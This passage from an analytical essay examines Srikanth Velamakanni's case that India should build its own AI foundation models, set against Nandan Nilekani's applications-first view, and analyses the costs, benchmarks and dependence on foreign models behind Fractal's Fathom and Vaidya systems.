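# Srikanth Velamakanni's case that India must build its own foundation models

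## The Indian debate and Nilekani's case for applications first

Srikanth Velamakanni, co-founder and group chief executive of the Indian artificial intelligence company Fractal, argues that India must build its own advanced AI models and not only apply those of American and Chinese companies. The conference Agentic AI Confluence bills Fractal as India's first publicly listed company whose whole business is AI. Velamakanni also chairs Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology industry, and is a founder-trustee of Plaksha University. He has a commercial stake in the question, since Fractal holds a government grant to build a model. Nandan Nilekani, co-founder and chairman of the outsourcing and consulting company Infosys, is the best-known advocate of the opposite approach. He would put India's money into computing infrastructure and applications.

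### What "building a model" can mean

The dispute is about foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. A large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a foundation model trained mainly on text to process and generate text. A company that wants a working model can train one from scratch, train somebody else's further, or use somebody else's as it is, and the costs differ enormously. People in the Indian debate often speak of "building" a model without distinguishing these options.

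Training from scratch starts with parameters (the model's internal numbers) set at random. A training program feeds the model vast amounts of text, has it repeatedly predict the next fragment, and slightly adjusts the parameters after each prediction to reduce the error. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, running for weeks or months.

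In post-training, a developer takes a pre-trained base model and trains it further on a smaller, more selective body of material, for instance to follow instructions or handle medical questions. Many reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, are made this way. The developer gives the model problems with checkable answers and reinforces the correct attempts. Fractal calls such a system a "large reasoning model", or LRM. Post-training usually costs far less than training from scratch, but the resulting model inherits much of the base model's abilities and limitations.

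Using a finished model requires no training. Most users reach it over the internet on the developer's servers, so the developer decides the price, who has access and which version they use. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot switch off downloaded copies, though it does not have to release the next version.

These distinctions explain why speakers differ on how much "sovereign AI" requires. The term means AI that a country can build, run or control without another country's permission. Some speakers accept a foreign open-weight model running on Indian servers, while others want the model to be trained in India.

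### From "totally hopeless" to the IndiaAI Mission

In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a visit to India that it was "totally hopeless" for small teams with limited budgets to compete with OpenAI in training foundation models. Many Indians took this as a judgment on their country. Altman returned on 5 February 2025 and, as Storyboard18 reported, told the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, that the remark was about cost at a particular moment and had perhaps been taken out of context. He withdrew less than the headlines suggested. He still thought that staying at the frontier of pre-trained models was expensive, but he said there had been progress in distillation, which uses a large model's output to train a smaller one, and in reasoning models, which were "still expensive" to train but "doable".

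By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported results comparable to those of Western models at a fraction of the cost and on less advanced chips. Vaishnaw wanted India to do the same, and asked why it could not build LLMs at low cost as it had done with Chandrayaan, its lunar programme.

The government had already committed to supporting both foundation models and applications. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million), or roughly $1.2 billion, over five years. Its slogan, in the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025), is "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India". One of its seven pillars funds Indian foundation models, and another funds applications in fields such as healthcare, agriculture and governance. The rest cover computing power, datasets, skills, startup finance and safety. The government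 received more than 500 proposals for the model pillar and picked four startups in the first phase: Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI. It added eight more model projects in September 2025.

Computing power takes the largest known share. *Build, Not Buy*, Bhandari's (2026) analysis for the think tank Carnegie India, puts it at around ₹4,568 crore, about 44% of the total. The mission set out to assemble 10,000 GPUs and had about 38,000 by late 2025, which it rents out at a subsidised ₹65 an hour. Companies training models and companies running farm-advice services can both use them, so this spending does not settle the dispute. But the government leans towards use when it describes its policy. In a 2026 press release cited by Bhandari, it said India was pursuing an "AI diffusion" strategy of deploying applications across sectors.

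### Nilekani's advice in 2024

Nilekani's opinion is unusually influential in India because he was the architect of Aadhaar, the digital identity system in which nearly all Indians are enrolled, and is closely associated with the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the instant payment network. Indians call such shared systems digital public infrastructure.

Nilekani's case begins with a prediction about prices. In September 2024 he told CNBC that many LLMs would appear around the world and "become more commoditized", with the value moving to the applications built on top (*Big AI models will be commoditized*). If several suppliers offer much the same thing, no buyer has to pay much for it, and a country that spent heavily to become one more supplier would earn little from it. At another event that year he said that India was "not in the arms race to build the next LLM" and could leave that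 race to people with capital, according to Inc42's *India Needs To Prioritise Citizen-First AI Models, Says Nandan Nilekani*.

The second step in Nilekani's argument is that the money would be better spent on other things. "Foundation models are not the best use of your money," he said in December 2024. If India had $50 billion to spend, it should build "compute, infrastructure, and AI cloud", which he called the raw materials and engines of the game (Business Today, *'If India has $50 billion to spend...'*, 2024). A good reason for this advice is that a data centre can run whichever model is best that year, including an Indian one, whereas a model can fall behind within months of its release. The sum was hypothetical, about forty times the IndiaAI Mission's whole five-year budget, and India's real choices involve far smaller amounts.

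Nilekani did support some model building. In late 2024 he proposed that India let Silicon Valley spend the billions on large models, use those models to produce synthetic data, and train small language models on it. In this technique, a developer prompts a large "teacher" model for many examples of the wanted behaviour, such as explanations or dialogues, and trains a much smaller "student" on them. Shaastra, the magazine of IIT Madras, describes this as common practice across big technology companies and gives Microsoft's Phi family of small models as an example. A small model is cheaper to train and run, which matters for a service meant for hundreds of millions of people with little money. But the student depends on the quality of the teacher's output, so a large model that writes poor Santali will produce poor Santali training data. Nilekani had also told CNBC that every part of the world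 with unique data would have to do something about training models for it, and he pointed to the companies already building for Indian languages.

Nilekani's $50 billion remark was a reply to Manish Gupta, the director of Google Research India, who had said a month earlier that with Aadhaar, Nilekani "did not start with use cases; he started with building foundations". This is a good point, but the analogy is imperfect. Nobody was offering India a ready-made identity system for a billion people, while several companies were selling LLMs. How well the analogy holds depends on how freely India can keep buying them, which Nilekani treated as a minor worry in 2024.

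### Has he changed his mind?

On 21 February 2025, a month after DeepSeek's breakthrough shook the industry, Nilekani said that LLMs were now commodities, that the cost of building them had dropped significantly, and that it was the right time for Indian companies to develop their own. DeepSeek had shown that "you don't need billions of dollars" for a reasonably good model, according to the Financial Express report *Nilekani: LLMs are now commodities* (2025).

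This shows how the commodity argument works against Nilekani's earlier conclusion. If models are becoming cheap to buy because they are becoming cheap to make, cost is a weaker reason not to make one. The two statements are still compatible, because in December he was ranking the uses of an enormous national budget, while in February he was telling companies that a modest bet had become reasonable. A "reasonably good" model is also well short of the frontier. In April he again played the matter down, saying that Indians "should not be losing sleep" over the lack of large models and that the national mission was moving ahead with small ones that needed scaling up, according to IANS's *India scaling up its AI mission, says Nandan Nilekani*.

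In 2026 Nilekani has talked mostly about diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. In *How India can do for AI adoption what UPI did for payments*, Nilekani (2026) starts with a Marathi-speaking farmer who consults a chatbot on a basic phone, and asks how to get from such examples to systems that work every day across thousands of institutions. That February he shared a stage at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. He said there that diffusion was "an art and a science" and took institutions, policy and negotiation with incumbents as well as technology. Outlook India's *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026) also reports him repeating his long-held wish that India become "the use-case capital of the world", which Velamakanni rejects as too small an ambition.

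At the Raisina Dialogue, a foreign policy conference, in March, Nilekani praised IIT Madras's work on AI tools in 22 Indian languages and said that AI must be affordable in rupees, not dollars, according to Business Today (2026). According to a hostile account of the same talk in *The Wrong Scale*, by the product consultant George, he added that there were plenty of models to choose from and that sovereignty was not the real issue for now. George replies that frontier models are nothing like a commodity. They differ in training data, safety rules and performance in Indian languages, so a government that switched would have to retest and rebuild its services. This is a fair objection to the word "commodity", since switching can be expensive even when there are many suppliers.

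Nilekani made his fullest recent statement of this case in a speech on 6 August 2026, some weeks after a US government order had cut foreigners off from an American frontier model. The order had not changed his advice. He said the West concentrates on larger models, more chips and more data centres, "but infrastructure eventually gets commoditised", and the value will shift to applications. IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026) summarises his position as building applications at scale rather than competing in advanced chips and LLMs. *India Will Become A Leader In Applied AI* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports the same speech and names education, agriculture and healthcare as the fields he had in mind.

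In 2024 Nilekani said the $50 billion should go to computing infrastructure. By August 2026 he was listing chips and data centres, along with models, among the things that lose their value. He may only have meant that India should not try to beat the Americans at building them, which would still allow it to buy plenty. But his emphasis has clearly shifted from infrastructure to applications, while his scepticism about an Indian frontier model, which is the part people argue about, has not changed.

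In October Nilekani added that AI would not be "winner take all", that many players would share the market, and that companies like Infosys would get more work (IANS, *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered*, 2026). Infosys makes its money installing technology for other firms, so Nilekani has a commercial stake here too. Others in the industry remain unconvinced. In November Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of Sarvam AI, warned that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony" (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026).

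### Two allies

Kumar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, reaches a similar conclusion from the state of Indian education. In The Federal's *Why India should stop worrying about building an AI foundational model*, he denies that India has missed its chance. He says the country could never have paid for decades of unproven research as the United States did, and now that much of the science is public, the work is "more an engineering problem". He thinks India's real shortage is people who can solve such problems, and describes graduates who can recite programming concepts but struggle to explain anything they have built. India also has no tradition to draw on, because for 40 years it has "never worked on the foundation layer" of computing, which includes operating systems and processors. Its companies have been good at applications, and he wants them to start there. Even in applications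 they lack customers willing to go first, so he wants large firms to buy from startups almost as a form of corporate social responsibility. His engineering point could equally support Velamakanni, since latecomers with enough money and skill can solve engineering problems. Vembu would answer that the skill has to come first, but he doesn't say how long India should wait for it or how engineers would acquire it without building models.

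*Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get*, published in March 2026 by the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, makes the most careful version of the case. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made capital expenditures of $91 billion in 2025, and the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget would have covered about five days of that. Given this gap in spending, the think tank expects a few companies to dominate frontier models and would settle for competition among firms from several countries, even if none is Indian. It defines sovereignty as a resilient technology ecosystem and the freedom to choose in the national interest, and argues that open-source models go a long way towards both. It considers their lag behind the frontier tolerable for most purposes. For example, an app could identify crop pests from photographs using a specialised model trained on local crops and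 diseases, with a small language model to let the farmer talk to it in her own language. The app would need no frontier LLM, and the bottleneck is data that nobody has yet collected. The institution would also make publicly funded models and code open to every Indian developer. It leaves room for an Indian model wherever one outperforms the alternatives, so its position is closer to Velamakanni's than the paper's title suggests. They disagree over whether India should also pay to try for the frontier.

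## Velamakanni's argument for Indian models and how it developed

Velamakanni came to this debate late, and there is no known statement of his from 2023 or 2024 on whether India should build its own foundation models. His earliest known public comments on a related subject are from April 2023, when he spoke about ChatGPT and the future of AI at a summit in Bangalore. Shanthi (2023) covered the talk for Entrepreneur India in *Unpacking What It Takes To Build Something Like ChatGPT*. In February 2024, Fractal launched Kalaido, an image generator that takes prompts in 18 Indian languages and was trained on a public dataset of 70 million images, according to Storyboard18's *Fractal launches Kalaido.ai* (2024).

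### The reasoning-model bid of March 2025

Velamakanni's first known argument for Indian models came with a funding application. In late March 2025 Fractal asked the IndiaAI Mission to help pay for what it called India's first large reasoning model, according to Inshorts' *Fractal Analytics proposes India's first Large Reasoning Model* (2025). News Minimalist's *Fractal Analytics seeks funding for India's first reasoning model* quotes Velamakanni as saying that India needed models that can "think and reason". He thought the days of pre-training were over. Fractal planned to add reasoning to open-source LLMs with permissive licences, including Indian ones, according to StartupTalky's *Fractal Analytics Makes a Bid for the First Large Reasoning Model*.

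On the technical side, Fractal argued that training models on more data with more chips, which had improved them for years, was bringing smaller and smaller gains as the supply of data ran out. A model can also do better if it computes for longer when it answers, as reasoning models do. Fractal considered this approach, called inference-time computation, cheaper and a quicker route for India to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.

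This is a sensible plan for a latecomer, but it does little for sovereignty. Unless somebody in India keeps pre-training base models, Indian developers depend on foreign companies to release new ones. Inference-time computation also makes each answer more expensive, which moves some of the cost from the developer to the user.

In May 2025 Fractal released a small reasoning model, made by post-training a Chinese one. Velamakanni called it "a tiny proof of what's possible" (Chawla, 2025, *Fractal launches Fathom-R1-14B*). Up to this point his view was close to that of Nilekani, who had said in February that falling costs made it the right time for Indian companies to develop models.

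### The panel argument of July 2025

He made a much more ambitious case that summer, on a panel organised by the business publication Founding Fuel and NatStrat, a New Delhi security think tank. Founding Fuel published the 90-minute video on 10 July 2025. The other panellists were Pankaj Saran, a former deputy national security adviser, Smita Purushottam, a former ambassador who founded the technology group SITARA, and Sundeep Waslekar, president of the Strategic Foresight Group. The discussion was about national power, which is unsurprising given the panellists' backgrounds.

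Velamakanni began by questioning what AI policy is for. He agreed that India should be the "use case capital", as Nilekani wants, but said that this "completely misses the point", which is "geostrategic advantage". Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit*, the published notes of the session, also quotes him as saying that China was building its own chips and models and could leapfrog its rivals.

The advantage he had in mind would come from AGI. "Let's say there's a 20% chance" of it within three years, he said, adding that whoever had it could attack any security installation in India. Later in the session he put the chance at "probably" 50 to 60% within five years. He compared AGI to an asteroid, saying that governments would be planning today if there were a 10% chance of one hitting the Earth within ten years.

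The two estimates are compatible only if the annual chance rises steeply. A 20% chance over three years is about 7% a year. To reach 50 to 60% after five years, the chance in each of the last two would have to be 21 to 29%. He may not have meant the estimates to fit so exactly, since "let's say" introduces an assumption rather than a forecast. His argument depends only on the chance being too high to ignore.

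If India is behind in a contest this important, he continued, it has to take risks. He compared its position to that of a cricket side that needs 150 runs with ten overs left. An over is six balls, so a single off each of the remaining 60 balls would leave the side 90 runs short. Trying to hit the ball over the boundary for six runs often gets the batter out, but it is the only way to win.

Velamakanni thinks Indian companies won't take such risks by themselves because they have plenty of easier opportunities. He therefore proposed a national mission with a single goal, to work out how to build the best models on the way to AGI. Ten big companies would each put in $20–25 million, and the government would match them four to one. The mission would advertise to Indians working on AI abroad. He was confident that they would join if the cause was big enough and that a leader would emerge "automatically".

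Velamakanni's position on this has changed considerably since March. Fractal proposed building models of up to 70 billion parameters on other people's work, when DeepSeek's R1 already had 671 billion. That programme alone seems unlikely to give India the geostrategic advantage he described in July.

### The sums

Velamakanni also said that India could afford to lose the money. According to the notes, he said that $40 billion is "0.1%" of a $4 trillion economy and that "We can waste 0.1%." The correct figure is 1%, ten times as much, and the error may be his or the note-taker's. Purushottam complained in the same session that India spends only 0.64% of its GDP on all research and development. That is about $26 billion a year, so spending $40 billion in one year would exceed the country's entire research spending.

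India could keep the cost to 0.1% of GDP a year by spreading the $40 billion over ten years. But Velamakanni thinks AGI is more likely than not within five years, and half of the money would arrive after that.

The matched fund would also be smaller than the "couple of billion" dollars he suggested. Ten companies giving $20–25 million each would raise $200–250 million, and the government would add four times as much, $800 million to $1 billion, for a total of $1.0–1.25 billion. To reach $2 billion at the same ratio, each company would have to give $40 million. The $1.0–1.25 billion total is about the size of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget and roughly 3% of the $40 billion. India could plausibly raise it, but the argument for a fund of this size is different from the argument for the $40 billion gamble.

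Companies have since been more willing to pay than he expected. In June 2026 Sarvam raised $300 million, half of it from the IT services company HCLTech, according to Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026). HCLTech's contribution was six times the most he had asked of any company. Still, nobody in India is offering money on the American scale. In a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint in June, Sharad Sanghi, chief executive of the AI cloud company Neysa, said that US venture capitalists would put hundreds of billions of dollars into loss-making model builders, and that India doesn't attract such capital.

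### Does a high chance of AGI justify the gamble?

Even if Velamakanni is right about AGI, the spending makes sense only if it improves India's chance of having the technology. Let p be the probability that AGI arrives in the period, and V the value to India of having a comparable system of its own when it does. Let q₀ be India's chance of having one without the programme, q₁ its chance with it, and C the cost. Leaving side benefits out, the programme is worth its cost if

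p × (q₁ − q₀) × V > C.

Velamakanni puts p at 55% and C at $40 billion. On those figures, if the programme raised India's chance by ten percentage points, it would pay off as long as the capability was worth more than about $730 billion. If it raised the chance by one point, the capability would have to be worth more than about $7.3 trillion, nearly twice the size of India's economy. If it didn't raise the chance at all, it would not be worth paying for even if AGI were certain. Velamakanni hasn't said how much he thinks the programme would raise India's chance.

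The difference may be small. In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank committed up to $500 billion over four years to their Stargate data centres (The Times of India, 2025), so even $40 billion would be small by comparison. Money also may not be the main constraint. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that India's AI mission had in practice concentrated on chips and, to some extent, Indian-language models, while neglecting data, talent and research. It warned that without these India would probably fall short of its goals. Velamakanni's plan does address talent, through the diaspora, but he offered no evidence that people would come back. The best precedents from the session came from other people. According to the notes, Taiwan and South Korea both got into chipmaking by acquiring plants abroad, and Taiwan also brought in critical talent.

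Some of the money would be useful even if India never came near AGI. It would train researchers, and the computing centres could run applications for farmers and hospitals. These benefits make Velamakanni's proposal easier to justify. But they are also what Nilekani wanted when he advised putting a hypothetical $50 billion into infrastructure, and India could get most of them without trying to build the best models in the world.

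The cricket comparison works because only winning counts in cricket. Losing by 90 runs is no worse than losing by ten, and unused wickets are worth nothing after the match. A side that is sure to lose by playing safe should therefore take risks, however poor its chances. This reasoning fails if a respectable second place is worth having, if the risky approach has no real chance of winning either, or if the stake has other good uses, as $40 billion certainly does for India.

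Much depends on whether AI will have a single winner. Velamakanni raised this with Aamod Sathe, a director of data science at Meta, in *Racing ahead with AI*, an interview for Fractal's magazine from around mid-2025. He described a school of thought which holds that whichever company is ahead when AI reaches AGI, even marginally, will dominate the market and capture all the economic surplus, but he did not say that he shared this view. Sathe doubted it because he thought established companies would keep their customers and distribution channels, and several could succeed at once. Velamakanni replied "Fair enough" and moved on.

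Sathe's answer is about markets, and a military lead may be more decisive than a commercial one. But if his answer also holds for countries, it strengthens the case for a steady Indian programme over hitting sixes, because a model a year behind the leaders would still be worth having. India could use it, for example, to find weaknesses in its own networks before somebody else did.

The asteroid comparison is a reason for India to prepare for AGI, which nobody on the panel disputed, but not a reason to prepare by building one. Waslekar took the danger just as seriously and wanted India to propose international limits on highly autonomous models. For the most scientific models, he wanted it to work with seven or eight emerging economies. Saran sided with Velamakanni on this point. He said India should build first and negotiate later because the world respects only capabilities, and noted that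 states had spent years negotiating nuclear treaties that never came into force.

### Autonomy, languages, cost and talent

People who want Indian models usually appeal to autonomy, languages, cost and talent. In his own statements, Velamakanni bases the case for building them almost entirely on autonomy, in the strong sense of power relative to other states. He uses cost and talent to argue that India can build models, not that it should.

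Velamakanni mentions languages only briefly. In September 2025, when the government selected Fractal's proposal, he wrote on LinkedIn that the project was "a national mission". He promised models "grounded in our linguistic and cultural context to ensure fairness, neutrality and sovereignty", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build* reported. But he went on to describe reasoning models, medical models and a benchmark based on India's toughest entrance exams. GenLoop's small models for all 22 scheduled languages, another of the mission's projects, are much more directly about language. He had also told Sathe that India produces nearly a quarter of the world's "digital exhaust", excluding China, and asked whether this gave it an advantage in building applications. Sathe said that most of it was too raw to train on.

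Naveen Ashish, a guest lecturer at Berkeley, and Jaijit Bhattacharya, who heads the Centre for Digital Economy Policy Research, make the language argument in full in *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*, an Outlook Business article that replies directly to Nilekani. They argue that imported models will always fall short in a country with 22 official languages and thousands of dialects, and that new techniques have made good models cheap. However, several of the techniques they recommend need a large model to begin with. These include distillation, pruning, which removes the parts a trained model can do without, and low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small fraction of an existing model. They make a good case for cheap adaptation, which Nilekani also favours, and a weaker one for training from scratch.

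Other well-known advocates want Indian models for different reasons. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the American AI search company Perplexity, answered Nilekani in January 2025, before Velamakanni had spoken publicly on the question. Srinivas argued from his own experience that India risked missing out if it avoided training models, according to NDTV. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of Infosys who now runs Vianai Systems, says India needs its own models to avoid becoming a passive consumer of foreign technology. He estimates that only 25,000 people in the world can build frontier models and wants India to spread the skills, according to Motilal Oswal's *India needs homegrown AI foundational models, says Vishal Sikka* (2026). If Sikka's figure is right, bringing even a few hundred of these people home would matter a great deal, but every leading AI company is competing for them.

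Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam has the most developed alternative to Velamakanni's argument. In *India needs a sovereign AI ecosystem* (August 2025), he described foundation models as infrastructure for education, government, finance and science, and said a country of India's size and diversity should build its own. He cites Aadhaar and UPI as proof that India can build such infrastructure for a billion people. He wants AI that answers cheaply, is easy to customise and runs close to its users. In November 2026 he added that models should work in Indian languages and by voice first, Business Standard reported. Like Velamakanni, he has a company that would benefit.

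Raghavan's case would hold even if AGI never came, since a farmer would still need a service that worked in her language. Velamakanni's case depends far more on AGI, and he is unusual in saying openly that the money might achieve nothing. But if AGI arrives within five years and gives its owners the power he fears, a good Marathi voice assistant will not protect India from that power.

### Sovereignty without self-sufficiency

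On 10 July 2026, a year to the day after the panel video, Bloomberg released the first episode of its podcast *Emerging*. Velamakanni was a guest with Ganesh Ramakrishnan, the IIT Bombay professor who leads BharatGen, which won the IndiaAI Mission's largest model grant. Weeks earlier, a US order had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's advanced models. According to AInauten News' *Emerging* (2026), Velamakanni argued that AI sovereignty should not be confused with full self-sufficiency. A second AInauten News summary describes his view as smart interdependence, combining national priorities and local capability with selective reliance on other countries. Both summaries paraphrase him, so the exact terms may not be his.

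Bloomberg called the last part of the episode "Why India still needs a frontier model", but its description doesn't attribute the argument to either guest. Ramakrishnan has his own reasons for sovereign AI. In an interview with The Federal, he emphasised "observability", the ability to see into every layer of the system and trace where results come from. His example was a tool at Amrita Hospitals that turns speech into medical summaries while protecting patients' privacy and consent. This is an argument for models that Indians can inspect, which need not be frontier models.

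Velamakanni's 2026 position does not contradict what he said on the panel. There he admired China's complete ecosystem but asked for Indian models, while Purushottam demanded a sovereign computing stack for India. The 2026 position does make his case more practical, because India would not have to make its own advanced chips first. It also fits Fractal's practice of building on foreign open models much better than his earlier rhetoric did.

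It also brings him closer to his opponents. Nilekani and the Takshashila Institution accept selective reliance on other countries too. Ruchica S reports in *Why Is Fractal's Founder Betting on Cheaper AI?* that Velamakanni told Fractal's shareholders in November 2026 that cheaper AI would create bigger markets. He and his opponents still disagree about which capabilities India must have at home. His argument from AGI implies that India must have a frontier model. But if that model were trained and run on imported chips, India would be exposed to whoever controls the supply, most of all in the kind of confrontation he warned about in 2025.

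## What Fractal's own models show about cost and talent

Fractal's releases partly test Velamakanni's claim that India can build good models. They show that a small team can improve an existing model very cheaply, but they are much weaker evidence of what it costs to build the original model.

### Fathom-R1-14B and the $499

In May 2025, Fractal released Fathom-R1-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters that specialises in competition mathematics. Fractal started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which two Chinese companies had developed. Alibaba pre-trained the underlying model, Qwen2.5-14B. DeepSeek then trained it on 800,000 samples generated by its much larger R1 model, according to SiliconFlow's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B*. The base model could therefore reason through hard problems before Fractal started work on it.

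Fractal's own contribution was a short round of training on well-chosen problems, as described on Fractal AI Research's model page, *Fathom-R1-14B*. The researchers gathered about 100,000 maths problems from public datasets and picked two small sets. For the first, they had OpenAI's o3-mini rate the problems' difficulty and kept about 5,000 harder ones with success rates between 20% and 70%. They trained one copy of the base model on worked solutions to these, going from easier to harder problems several times. They trained another copy on 9,500 problems with success rates of 40% or less, each with the shortest chain of reasoning they could get. Then they merged the two copies by averaging their parameters.

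The first copy took 48 hours of H100 GPU time and cost $136, and the second took 128 hours and cost $363. Eight GPUs could do both runs in less than a day. Fractal tested the result on two American school mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT.

| Model | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, majority of 64 | HMMT 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base model | 45.5% | 63.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
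| Fathom-R1-14B | 52.7% | 76.7% | 35.3% | 56.7% |
| OpenAI o4-mini (low) | 60.2% | 76.7% | 39.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, full size | 61.3% | 83.3% | 42.2% | 56.7% |

Fractal advertised reasoning "at o4-mini level". This is true if each model answers every question 64 times and only its most common answer counts. With a single attempt, Fathom scored about 7.5 points below o4-mini on AIME, and o4-mini was on its low setting. AIME has only 30 questions, so Fathom's majority-vote improvement over its base model amounts to four questions. Fractal also limited answers to about 16,000 tokens (fragments of text), half of what DeepSeek had allowed in its own tests, so the base model may have scored lower than it could have. Still, Fathom improved on both competitions and on a science test, GPQA-Diamond, although its training data contained only mathematics. It was a good result for $499 in 2025,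 though the models it was compared with are now old.

The $499 covers only GPU time, at about $2.84 an hour. It leaves out salaries and the $967 Fractal spent on another version, which used reinforcement learning and did slightly worse. It also leaves out the much larger cost of the base model, which Alibaba and DeepSeek had paid for and given away. An Indian company starting from random parameters could not have made Fathom-R1-14B for anything like $499. Fractal names the base model in the page's title, but on an earnings call in March 2026 the company described the model to investors as "a large reasoning foundation model" (Fractal, 2026), without mentioning where it came from.

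### Fathom-DeepResearch

Fractal's next system involved more original research. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) describes two models with four billion parameters each. One searches the web for evidence, and the other turns that evidence into a report with citations. Both start from another Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B.

The researchers trained the search model by reinforcement learning. It makes five attempts at each question, and the training program reinforces those that score better than the group's average. If all five succeed or all five fail, the model has no difference to learn from, and training can become unstable. To address this, Fractal dropped questions the model had nearly mastered, gave more weight to the informative ones, and swapped in an earlier success when every new attempt failed. On WebWalker, a benchmark for finding information on websites, accuracy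 was 39.0% with this method and 33.8% with the standard one. The answers were also shorter, at about 5,000 tokens instead of 9,000.

A model rewarded only for correct answers also tends to repeat the same searches, so the researchers added a second stage of training that penalised redundant searches and gave wrong answers some credit for real exploration. This raised the score on FRAMES, another search benchmark, to 64.8%, compared with 58.2% under the ordinary reward.

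The finished model averaged 52.1% across five search benchmarks. The base model with the same kind of search access scored 27.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 46.5% and its o3 scored 68.1%. On a separate benchmark, the full system's reports scored 45.5, close to the 47.0 of OpenAI's Deep Research product, but only 56% of its citations were accurate, compared with 78% for OpenAI's.

Singh and colleagues used a single machine with eight H100s, but they also relied heavily on OpenAI's models. They used o3 and o4-mini to write and check the roughly 5,000 training questions, and GPT-4o to reword them to remove easy clues. They used GPT-5 to write the 2,500 example plans and reports for the writing model, and GPT-4.1 to judge the search steps. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini read web pages for the search model during training and testing.

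This is very close to the synthetic-data method that Nilekani recommended in 2024. Fractal's most impressive research is thus also good evidence that his approach works, and that it depends on access to American models.

The evidence on talent is encouraging but narrow. Fractal's research group also lists a silver medal in a 2024 AI mathematics olympiad and a win in an AI programming contest, and two of its members worked on both Fathom projects. These people are clearly good at post-training, but the Fathom projects did not test the other skills needed to pre-train a large model, such as preparing trillions of tokens of text and keeping thousands of GPUs working together for weeks.

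### The large reasoning model

Fractal's March 2025 proposal was much bigger. StartupTalky reported that the company put the total cost at ₹118.8 crore and asked the government for ₹76.6 crore. It planned a small model of 2–7 billion parameters, a medium one of 20–32 billion and a large one of 70 billion, with up to a trillion training tokens. After the selection in September, Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders* put the government's support at ₹34.58 crore, or about $3.9 million. That is 45% of what Fractal had asked for and 29% of the planned cost.

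Most of this is probably computing time rather than cash, although no public breakdown is known. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the mission pays the whole computing bill for companies building foundation models, but only 40% for other AI work. The delays also suggest that the support is mostly computing time. Around the time of Fractal's stock market listing in February 2026, Whalesbook's *Fractal Analytics IPO Priced Lower Amid GPU Woes* reported that the company was still waiting for the government to allocate GPUs. The new launch target was 15 August, India's Independence Day. Velamakanni did not mention the model in his opening remarks to investors three weeks before that date, and there was no known release by early December 2026.

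Fractal has not said that it will train the model from scratch. It proposed adding reasoning to existing open models, but the trillion tokens make its plan less clear. Training Fathom-R1-14B took only about 14,500 examples of at most 16,000 tokens each, which is under 250 million tokens for one pass through the data. A trillion is over 4,000 times as many. Fractal may have meant to continue pre-training an existing model for a long period, which would be a more serious undertaking than Fathom.

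A standard estimate shows how large the training run would be. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For the largest model this gives

6 × 70 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 4.2 × 10²³ operations.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic gives a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations for most of the models it released in 2026. That ceiling is about 240 times higher.

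The comparison is rough. Anthropic's figure is an upper limit, so the real gap could be much smaller. Fractal's figure omits the computing used to train the base model, and the formula fits reinforcement learning badly because the model must also generate all its attempts. The 240-fold difference in computing also doesn't translate into an equal difference in capability. Anthropic attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which helps a latecomer if its researchers can discover or copy the improvements.

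The same estimate suggests that a lack of money is not delaying Fractal. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for a well-run project, the training run would take about 290,000 GPU-hours. At the price Fractal paid for Fathom, this would cost about $830,000, roughly a fifth of the reported award. Failed experiments, data and staff would add a great deal to the cost. But the run would use only about 3% of the 9.3 million GPU-hours that the government had approved for 237 projects by July 2026, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

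Fractal's medical model is further along. The proposal the government selected included specialised medical reasoning models, and Fractal presents its healthcare assistant, Vaidya, as part of the mission. It launched Vaidya 2.0 in February 2026, and says this was the first model to score above 50 on the hard version of OpenAI's HealthBench, a medical benchmark. In July it signed an agreement with Mumbai's municipal corporation to try Vaidya in several public hospitals. The city will look at staff training, citizens' feedback and doctors' experience before deciding whether to extend the pilot. The pilot should be better evidence than the benchmark of whether Vaidya is useful, though neither will show how much of the model Fractal built itself.

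Velamakanni told investors in March that if 1.4 billion Indians used Vaidya, their feedback could help Fractal and India achieve "frontier AI". This plan starts with getting an application into wide use, much as Nilekani recommends. Feedback from patients could improve a medical model, but it is harder to see how it would make up for a lack of the pre-training and computing power that frontier models need.

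### Sarvam and BharatGen

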